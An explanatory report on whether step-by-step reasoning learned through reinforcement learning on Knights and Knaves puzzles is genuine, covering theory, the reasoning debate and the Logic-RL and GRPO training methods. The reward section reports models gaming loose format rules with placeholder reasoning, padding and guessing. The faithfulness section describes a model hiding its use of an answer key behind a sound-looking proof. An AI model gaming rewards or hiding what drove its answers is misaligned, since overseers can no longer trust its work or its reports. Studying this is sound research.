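# Step-by-step reasoning from reinforcement learning on logic problems, and how to test whether it is genuine

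## Background: logic puzzles, written reasoning and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out a long solution before giving an answer. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a logic puzzle, the trace often reads like a patient student's work, full of suppositions and contradictions. The model may have reached its answer through those steps, or it may have matched the puzzle to a familiar pattern and produced plausible steps alongside. Telling the two apart takes experiments, which are hard to understand without knowing something about how the training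 works.

### The stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks with a stack of layers in which each position in the text can draw on information from earlier positions. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that the network's computation is deterministic and that the randomness comes from sampling. The same model can therefore solve a puzzle on its first attempt and fail it on its second, which matters both for training and for measuring its effects.

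Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. It adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to minimise the average of −log p(next token), so that the network gives high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the initial phase. That phase and two shorter ones on selected text took about 47 days. Post-training, which covers everything afterwards, took about nine days.

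A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. However, pretraining data can also contain many examples of written reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model included a significant volume of reasoning traces, among them web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The Olmo team deliberately included traces in the later part of its pretraining data. When a model starts to reason at length during reinforcement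 learning, it may therefore have learned some of that behaviour in pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the training data are now prompts paired with good responses. Lambert describes SFT's main effect as teaching the format of answers and the basics of following instructions. If the example responses contain worked solutions, the model learns to write worked solutions. Someone has to supply those solutions, however, and Guo and colleagues argue that human solutions make imperfect targets because they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into finding them. Many developers follow SFT with preference tuning, which trains the model on comparisons between better and worse responses.

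In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses to a problem, called rollouts, instead of imitating example responses. A reward function scores each rollout, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable. Training raises J = E[R(x, y)], the expected reward R for a response y that the model samples for a problem x. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes R by checking the final answer. This is called an outcome reward because it depends on the answer, and often on the format of the response, but not on the intermediate steps. A rollout with a bad argument and a right answer therefore scores as well as one with a proof. The base model is the model before this stage, which may have had only pretraining or SFT as well. Any claim about what reinforcement learning added is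 a comparison with this base model.

### Why writing steps can help

To produce one token, a transformer passes information through its layers once, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. If a problem needs fifty operations, each using the result of the one before, a model that answers immediately has to fit all fifty into a single pass. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it can do a few operations at a time, write down the result and read it back as input for the next ones.

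Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a trace, a transformer can perform at most as many operations in sequence as it has layers, and writing T steps raises that limit to T. They proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers, writing T intermediate tokens, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT operations) with T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which splits up well into parallel parts, needed very few layers even without a trace. The other three, such as composing a long series of permutations, seem to require working in order. On these, models without a trace needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with a trace succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers.

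The length of the trace matters too. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, a transformer gains almost nothing. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of steps grows as some power of the length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for "feasible". Some of the gaps between these classes of problems rest on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) note in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that these theorems establish that suitable parameters exist but do not guarantee that training will find them.

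Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested what the written tokens contribute. They prompted two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, to replace the working with a row of dots, one for each character in the needed equation. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same as with no working at all. The theory suggests this is because dots give the network more positions to compute over but convey no intermediate results when read back. Writing the working after the answer did not help either, so the benefit of writing it first did not come simply from activating relevant knowledge. Both results come from models that had examples in the prompt and no training on such traces, and they do not show how much a given answer depends on a given trace.

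### The Knights and Knaves puzzle

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver reads what the characters say and works out who is which. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such puzzles by reinforcement learning, give an example with two people:

- Zoey says: "Oliver is not a knight."
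- Oliver says: "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave."

An "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false. With two people, there are four possible ways to assign each the role of knight or knave. An assignment is consistent with the puzzle if it makes every knight's statement true and every knave's statement false.

| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Result |
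|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | false | Fails: two knights have said something false |
| knight | knave | true | true | Fails: Oliver, a knave, has told the truth |
| knave | knight | false | true | Survives |
| knave | knave | true | false | Fails: Zoey, a knave, has told the truth |

Only "Zoey knave, Oliver knight" is left. A solver can also reach this answer without going through the whole table. Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver is a knave, both halves of Oliver's statement are false, and the statement as a whole is true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave, Zoey's statement is false, and Oliver is a knight. Each sentence is a short step from the ones before it, and a trace gives the solver room to write out such steps.

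An even quicker method starts with Oliver's statement, which fits the rules only in the last two rows of the table. This statement alone is enough to show that Zoey is a knave, whatever Oliver is. Someone who guesses blindly will be right one time in four. Every route that reaches the correct answer, including a lucky guess, earns the same outcome reward.

The puzzles suit research for practical reasons. A short program can generate practically unlimited new ones, so the experimenter can test a model on instances that did not exist when its developers collected the training data, although the model has very likely seen puzzles of this type on the web. The experimenter can also adjust the size. Xie and colleagues varied the number of characters from two to eight and combined one to four logical operators in the statements. Eight characters allow 256 assignments, so a lucky guess of the full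 answer is rare. In popular collections of mathematics problems, the number of deductions varies from problem to problem and the experimenter cannot set it. The generator also guarantees that each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a few lines of code can check the model's answer. No human grader or second model has to judge the response, so the model has one thing fewer to exploit during training.

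### From chain-of-thought prompting to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers had trained models on worked solutions for some years before 2022, but the solutions were expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without any training by putting eight worked examples into the prompt, which the model imitated on a new problem. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than without it. That threshold applied to prompting in 2022, and later training methods enabled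 much smaller models to produce long reasoning traces.

Researchers next trained models on traces that the models had produced themselves. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write a rationale and an answer for each problem in a dataset. They fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until progress stopped. GPT-J then scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

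STaR looks like repeated SFT, but its authors showed that it approximates reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ the rationale and answer that the model sampled. The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of STaR's training set. The method assumes that rationales with correct answers are better than the rest. There was some support for this in the prompting work: when Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions, 48 had sound working and two had arrived at the answer by coincidence. But STaR also had a device that cuts the other way. Where the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the answer as a hint, collected the rationale it then wrote,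 and trained on that rationale with the hint deleted. The model was practising justifications for answers it had already seen.

OpenAI's o1 model brought large-scale reinforcement learning on traces to public attention. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, while the company's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. OpenAI showed users a summary of the trace and kept the original hidden, partly for competitive reasons. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI did not release the training recipe either, so outside researchers could study little beyond o1's scores.

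DeepSeek changed that in January 2025, when it released R1 with downloadable weights, readable traces and a description of the method, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. The most informative part describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, for which Guo and colleagues skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without example solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between designated tags. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. Part of that growth in length was a jump when the team doubled the maximum length. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the team began with SFT on several thousand curated examples, then alternated further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

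R1-Zero showed that a simple outcome reward can train a pretrained model to write long, effective solutions without demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning created the underlying skill. Guo and colleagues write that the base model could already generate plausible solutions because it had seen reasoning text, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones.

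According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, most modern language models used intermediate reasoning of this kind by August 2026. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook lists RLVR as one of the three main methods of post-training. The strongest of these models far surpass o1 and R1, but much of the controlled evidence about how trained models reason still comes from models with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters.

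## Deciding what "the model reasons" is supposed to mean

Someone who says that a model "really reasons" may mean that it answers hard questions correctly, that the text it writes accurately describes how it reached its answers, or something in between. Many arguments about whether models reason make no progress because one side defends the claim about answers while the other attacks the claim about text.

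### Five claims that can come apart

In the earlier puzzle, Zoey is a knave who accuses Oliver, a knight, of being a knave. Changing the last word of Oliver's statement, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave", to "knight" reverses the answer. This small change helps show how a model can pass one test and fail the next.

| Claim | What would show it false | A model that passes this and fails the next |
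|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the answers are right | The model does no better than guessing on fresh puzzles | It solves the original but gives the same answer after the one-word change |
| Transfer: the method carries over to changed problems | New names, wording, sizes or rules cut accuracy by more than any added difficulty explains | It solves both versions but writes that Zoey is a knave "because only knaves accuse people", which is not a rule |
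| Validity: the written steps are sound | A checker finds steps that do not follow from the puzzle and the earlier steps | Every step is sound, but the model answers just as well when someone deletes them |
| Causal importance: the answer depends on the steps | Removing or altering the steps leaves the answer as it was | It copies the solution from a key left in the prompt, writes a sound proof without mentioning the key, and reads its final answer off the proof |
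| Faithfulness: the steps reflect the internal computation | Something that drove the answer is missing from the steps, or the model's activations reveal a different route | (last claim) |

For a single response, one counterexample is enough. For a model, each claim is about how often it holds, and under what conditions.

A model can fail one claim in the table and still pass a later one. For example, its answer can depend on invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore treats usefulness and validity as distinct properties. In that paper, training on written steps improved a model's accuracy on unfamiliar school mathematics, even though many of its correct answers on the deepest problems came with invalid traces.

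Which claim matters most depends on the purpose. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability, while faithfulness concerns the trace as an explanation. That seems right for someone who wants to know whether training taught a model to solve logic puzzles, because writing a sound derivation is an achievement even if the model already had the answer. But someone who monitors a model by reading its traces would be misled by a sound derivation that hides the model's use of an answer key.

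The vocabulary varies between papers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the trace. Much of that definition falls under what this report calls causal importance.

### Pattern matching, in terms that a test can check

"Pattern matching" is the usual alternative to reasoning, and the phrase is only useful if it predicts where a model will fail. It can mean any of these:

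- Recalling a stored instance. The model has seen the puzzle, or a near copy, and reproduces its answer. It should do well on old puzzles, badly on new ones, and miss the one-word change.
- Using a surface cue that correlates with the answer. Suppose that a careless generator made the last speaker a knight in 80% of puzzles. A model that had learned only this cue would look competent until someone tested it on puzzles where the last speaker is usually a knave.
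- Applying a memorised template outside its range. If one character calls another a knave, the two must be of different types, whichever of them is lying. That stops being true when the puzzle adds a character who can lie or tell the truth at will. A model that still applies the template will make predictable errors.

The template is a good way to infer answers to the problems it fits, and a practised human solver would use it too. The test therefore has to include problems that the template doesn't fit.

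In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) work out which new inputs a learner can handle by pattern matching alone. They count two fragments of input as equivalent if both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and swapping them never changes the result. For example, a model that had often seen "Oliver is not a knight" and "Oliver is a knave" produce the same answers could swap one for the other in a new puzzle. A learner that relies only on such swaps can handle a new input if a chain of them connects it to a training example. These inputs make up the "coverage" of the training data, which an algorithm can compute before anyone tests the model.

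The team trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a task with two lookups, each in a random table. The first combines two symbols into an intermediate value, and the second combines that value with a third symbol. Inside coverage, the models learned an example faster when more contexts supported the swap, and a single context was not enough in practice. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training continued. This failure was unavoidable because a random table has no rule for working out a missing entry. Knights and Knaves does have rules, so a model that succeeds outside coverage there must be using something more than these swaps.

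An earlier paper, *Faith and Fate* (2023), found that when transformers solved an unseen multi-step problem correctly, its partial computations had appeared more often in the training data than those of problems they got wrong. This is only a correlation, and common computations may also be easier.

### Shortcuts in multi-step tasks

In a task with several steps, a shortcut is a route to the answer that skips the intermediate results. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens inside models that answer multi-step questions without writing anything down. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The two-step route goes through France, which researchers call the bridge entity. But "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" occur together so often that a model can go directly from one to the other. The survey describes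 experiments by Yang and colleagues, who found that models build an internal representation of the bridge entity when they take the two-step route, but not when they take the shortcut. Without the direct shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

Other shortcuts exploit the form of the problem. Lin and colleagues found models doing arithmetic as though the order of the terms never mattered, which worked on problems that followed a fixed template but failed when the premises came in random order. Training sometimes removes a shortcut. Pan and colleagues also describe pretrained models that guessed whatever looked plausible when the prompt contained distracting facts. After fine-tuning, the models instead retrieved each intermediate result in turn.

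These results concern models that reason without writing out their steps, but a model can still use shortcuts when it does write them out. Dutta and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that a model attempted to solve the problem directly from the question while also following the written procedure, and that the two processes converged in later layers. A single answer can therefore come partly from the steps and partly from a shortcut.

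### The dispute over what counts as reasoning

Hardly anyone denies that writing out the reasoning text improves the answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that the method works for reasoning models, that the text does not necessarily match what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed. People disagree about what to call this and, to some extent, about the facts.

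Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University is the most sceptical about the text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, set aside whether the traces are human-like. They ask whether the prompt and trace together lead to the solution in any logically interpretable way. Their main evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found correct solutions after invalid traces, and roughly equal accuracy from models trained on traces that belonged to other mazes. The group suggests, as a speculation, that the tokens act as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text PA such that

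P(correct | T + PA) > P(correct | T)

and nothing requires PA to make sense to a person. They also worry about misplaced trust. When they showed people a model's traces alongside its answers, people became more likely to accept wrong answers.

This is good evidence that text can help without being reasoning, but weaker evidence about any particular large model. Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes because they consider the long, ambiguous traces of models like R1 nearly impossible to check.

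Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that the text is not a faithful explanation, but they argue that it carries the model's work from one step to the next. They compare it to a whiteboard used by someone who loses all memory of a problem every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. The board carries everything from one interval to the next, yet it may omit most of the thinking, and the words may be in a private code. They illustrate such a code with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones, and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A second program adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten when it reads, so its working runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. It is just as effective, but a reader who took its working literally would be wrong about every number. An answer can therefore depend on every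 token of a trace that is not faithful. Whether real models use codes like this is a separate, empirical question.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think that imitating reasoning is enough to count as reasoning. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that having this ability can be purely a matter of behaviour. In their view, a model has it if it imitates a person thinking aloud, tests the paths it has written and corrects itself. People also learn to reason by copying others, and often use methods they do not fully understand. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models' reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense and grounding in the world.

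Under this definition, correct answers and a fair amount of transfer would nearly establish that a model reasons, and unfaithful traces would not refute it. The disagreement with Kambhampati's group is therefore partly about what "reasons" means. But Kempt and Lavie also write that one wrong step will carry through to the output. That is a claim that the steps causally affect the output, and as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the maze results.

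Sceptics often infer that models are pattern matching because irrelevant details cause them to make mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people are any different. They gave everyday questions about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant has to say where Chicago is now. The answer is still north, whether the question is about a distant place like Chicago or a nearby object like a painting, but people were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects. Overall they scored 71%. Their accuracy across the types of question closely tracked that of the open model Gemma-4-12B, with a correlation of 0.89. The models' neurons that were sensitive to specific content contributed more to this resemblance than those sensitive to abstract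 structure.

The authors deliberately avoided formal logic, so the study does not show how people solve Knights and Knaves. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 also scored higher than the human participants, at 90% and 87%, but resembled them less. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a model does not reason simply because it fails when the wording changes, since by that standard people often do not reason either.

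Some philosophers would require more for reasoning than any of the five claims does. Paul Boghossian holds that in an inference the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) contrasts this with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that explicit "taking" occurs only in richer kinds of inference. By contrast, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that reasoning in a language model is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. Experiments on puzzles will not settle which view is right, and a developer does not need to know.

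By July 2026 the argument had become heated. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. An OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, that May, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model reasons as a human would. He called critical results from Apple wrong and attributed them to a training quirk that had disappeared by GPT-5.5. The researchers in the article agreed that the newest systems may not share the failures of small open models.

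The two men are largely talking about different claims. Solving an open problem rules out recall of a stored answer and is strong evidence of transfer. Kambhampati's doubts are mainly about the text, and outsiders have little evidence on this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not show their models' raw traces. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, cared less about the word "reasoning" than about having a system that applies an algorithm reliably.

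### Reasoning and pattern recognition as a matter of degree

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum, distinguished by how much of the preceding text the model needs to choose the next token. If a short stretch of recent text is enough, the model can learn many small transitions and chain them together. If the choice depends on most of the text, the model has to recognise a large pattern as a whole.

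They make this exact with a de Bruijn graph. Suppose that the last c tokens determine which tokens may come next. Each node of the graph is a string of c tokens, and each edge appends a token and drops the oldest, so that 0110 followed by 1 leads to 1101. After some pruning to remove loops, a reasoning trace is a path from a start node to an answer node. The number of edges grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary, while the number of paths can grow exponentially. A path counts as covered once each of its edges has appeared somewhere in training. For training paths picked at random, the expected number needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all paths satisfies

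P_ε ≤ |E| / ε

where |E| is the number of edges. Covering 95% of the paths therefore takes at most 20 examples per edge, however many paths there are. The authors also prove that, in a family of these graphs, paths of at most 2c + 1 tokens are enough to include every edge, although the longest paths are far longer. Short examples can thus contain everything that a long problem needs. In experiments, transformers reproduced over 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion.

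Ordinary traces are less tidy, but a trainer can move them in this direction by making the model restate its current conclusions as it works. In a Knights and Knaves trace, this might be a line such as "Zoey is a knave, Oliver is undecided", after which the earlier working no longer matters. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve equations. Some copies learned to write out the current equation after every operation, some after every few, and some never. The copy that always restated the equation scored 97.3%, while the copy that never did scored 58.7%, only slightly above the 56.4% of a copy trained to answer with no trace. Incorrect steps preceded 16.6% of the correct answers from the copy that never restated the equation, and none of those from the copy that always did.

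The researchers then replaced some of the model's operations in the traces with random ones. Adding five to both sides of an equation does not change its solution, but a step-by-step solver has to work from the new equation. At the highest rate of interference, the copy that never restated solved 428 problems, compared with 190 for the copy that always did. It was more robust because its answers depended little on its steps. Constant restating made the steps valid and causally important, but it also made errors spread. The researchers recommend a moderate amount of restating.

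The spectrum runs across separate copies of one base model, each with different training data, so it does not show a single model switching between the two modes as a problem demands. The theory's prediction about longer problems also held only in part. With constant restating, accuracy on equations was mostly stable up to 12 operations, the longest in training, and then fell. A sceptic could say that the "reasoning" end is still pattern matching, since the model has to learn each small transition from examples. A defender could reply that a proof is also a chain of small, familiar steps. In practice, the difference is that the model can recombine small steps to solve problems it has never seen, which it cannot do with a template for a whole problem.

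To test whether existing reasoning models work this way, Nadgir and colleagues let two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, see only the prompt and their own most recent tokens. With a window about one-tenth as long as the average trace, both kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. When the smaller model could see only a random selection of earlier tokens instead of the most recent ones, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell almost to zero. One would expect these results from a model that chains local steps, though the experiment did not check whether those steps were valid.

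## Training a model on logic puzzles by reinforcement learning

Logic-RL, the training recipe that Xie and colleagues published in February 2025, is a good case to follow from start to finish because it is small. It needs fewer than 5,000 generated puzzles, a reward that fits in a few lines of code, and a model with 7 billion parameters. Other groups have since trained different models on the same kind of puzzle with different algorithms, which helps show how much the results depend on those choices.

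### Puzzles, prompt and starting model

A program generated Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. The training data contained no worked solutions for the model to imitate. Puzzles with two and eight characters appeared only in testing.

The model is prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer, a numbered list of who is a knight and who is a knave, between another. Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, so that the model's first word is already part of its reasoning. This makes the format much easier to follow for a model that has had only pretraining.

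The team tried several starting models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the required format, and penalties did not fully stop this. The plain pretrained 7B model and its instruction-tuned version had nearly identical training curves, but the instruction-tuned version scored slightly higher on test puzzles. The main experiment therefore starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model that could already follow instructions.

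### The reward, and how models gamed it

Each rollout gets a format score and an answer score, and the reward is their sum.

| Rollout | Format score | Answer score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, every role correct | +1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right format, some roles wrong | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong format, no readable answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The reward gives no partial credit, so a seven-person answer with one mistake scores −0.5, the same as one with four. Published descriptions differ on when to give the lowest answer score, −2. Xie and colleagues give it when the answer is missing or unreadable, while *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the reward, describes it as the score for a completely incorrect answer. Anyone copying the scheme must decide how to score a readable answer that gets every person wrong.

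The reward also favours guessing over giving no answer when the model can't solve a puzzle. A random guess in the right format earns about −0.06 on average on a three-person puzzle, where one guess in eight is correct, and about −0.47 on a seven-person puzzle. Giving no answer earns −3.

Early versions of the rules were looser, and the models exploited them. Some rollouts skipped the reasoning section and answered at once, or put the reasoning inside the answer tags. Some filled the reasoning section with a copy of the question or with the words "thinking process here". Others guessed repeatedly, padded the answer with irrelevant text, or went back to reasoning after answering. Xie and colleagues also list correct answers arranged so that the program could not extract them, but that is a formatting failure, since the model loses points for it.

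They responded by tightening the rules until each tag had to appear exactly once, in the right order, with an answer the program could read. They call the result "nearly unhackable", which is plausible for the format but less so for their further requirement that the reasoning section contain genuine reasoning. The format check matches text patterns, so it can catch a placeholder phrase but not a bad deduction.

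### One update, worked through

The algorithm that most later work applies to these puzzles is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. For each puzzle, the model writes a group of G rollouts. GRPO then converts each rollout's reward rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

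Suppose that the model writes eight rollouts for one puzzle. Two are correct and score 3, five are well formatted but wrong and score −0.5, and one runs out of space before it answers and scores −3. The mean is (6 − 2.5 − 3) / 8 = 0.0625. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean:

√[(2 × 2.9375² + 5 × 0.5625² + 3.0625²) / 8] ≈ 1.88

| Number of rollouts | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
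|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +2.9375 | +1.56 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5625 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −3 | −3.0625 | −1.63 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts, lowers it slightly for tokens in the five wrong ones, and lowers it most for tokens in the unfinished one. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a correct rollout contains a mistaken deduction, the update reinforces the mistake too. The method relies on good steps appearing in correct rollouts more often than bad steps do, over many rollouts.

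The same reward can have the opposite effect in a different group. If seven rollouts score −3 and one scores −0.5 for a wrong but well-formatted answer, that one gets an advantage of about +2.65. Early in training, the model can therefore learn the format from puzzles it never solves.

Once the model has learned the format, eight wrong answers all score −0.5. Their mean is also −0.5, so each score's distance from the mean is zero, and so is its advantage. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens with eight correct answers, because the model learns nothing about the puzzle when all the scores in a group are equal.

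The full objective, which training tries to increase, is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

with ρᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ) and Dᵢₜ = π_ref(oᵢₜ) / π_θ(oᵢₜ) − log[π_ref(oᵢₜ) / π_θ(oᵢₜ)] − 1.

- E is the average over puzzles and over the groups of rollouts that the model samples for them.
- oᵢ is the i-th rollout in the group, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and oᵢₜ is its t-th token.
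- π_θ(oᵢₜ) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, gives to that token after the puzzle and the preceding tokens.
- π_old is the same probability under the model as it was when it wrote the rollouts, so ρᵢₜ measures how far the update has moved that token.
- ε limits the movement.
- π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, Dᵢₜ estimates how far training has drifted from that copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

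Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. If the token belongs to a correct rollout, clipping removes any incentive to raise its probability above 0.60. If the rollout is wrong, clipping removes any incentive to lower the probability below 0.40. This prevents a few lucky or unlucky rollouts from changing the model too much at once. The drift penalty is much weaker. When training has doubled a token's probability, D is about 0.19. With β at 0.001, the value Yang and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.56.

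The factor 1/|oᵢ| makes a token in a 500-token solution count four times as much as a token in a 2,000-token one. Yang and colleagues regard this as a bias towards short responses and average over all the tokens in the batch instead. The factor also reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, and other researchers have blamed this sort of bias for responses that grow longer without getting better.

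Tokens also influence the update unequally. Yang and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions about the network, that a token's influence is roughly proportional to one minus its probability. A token that the model gave a 10% chance therefore has about 90 times the influence of one it gave a 99% chance. Most tokens in a typical trace are near-certain, but the few improbable ones dominate the update. Among tokens that the update should have made more probable, those that started above 75% became more probable slightly less than half the time. Reducing the weight of improbable tokens improved the puzzle accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 35.9% relative to plain GRPO, and adding a second remedy raised the gain to 46.2%. The benefit was greatest on puzzles with many characters, where correct rollouts are scarce and each one matters more for training.

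### How REINFORCE++ and PPO differ

Xie and colleagues used REINFORCE++ for their main result, rather than GRPO. REINFORCE++ compares each rollout with the average of the whole batch of puzzles, not just its own group. They also borrowed GRPO's drift penalty.

GRPO and REINFORCE++ differ when a batch combines the group from the worked example with an easy puzzle that the model solved eight times out of eight. Under GRPO the easy puzzle contributes nothing. Under REINFORCE++ it contributes as much per correct rollout as the harder one, because the average reward over all 16 rollouts is about 1.53 and every correct rollout is 1.47 above that before scaling. Eight wrong answers to a very hard puzzle would all fall below the batch average, and the update would discourage all of them without indicating what would have been better.

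Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, describe this as a trade-off. Ideally, one would subtract the reward the model can expect on that particular puzzle. The group average estimates this reward, but it is noisy because it uses only a few rollouts, often 16 or fewer even in industrial training. The batch average is steadier but systematically wrong whenever puzzles differ in difficulty. They propose a weighted mixture that gives more weight to the batch average when rewards within groups vary a lot, and to the group average when the puzzles differ a lot. They also note more recent findings that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the objective without improving results, so some developers omit that step.

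GRPO takes its clipping from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. According to Yang and colleagues, the value model is at least as large as the language model, and GRPO halves the memory needed by omitting it.

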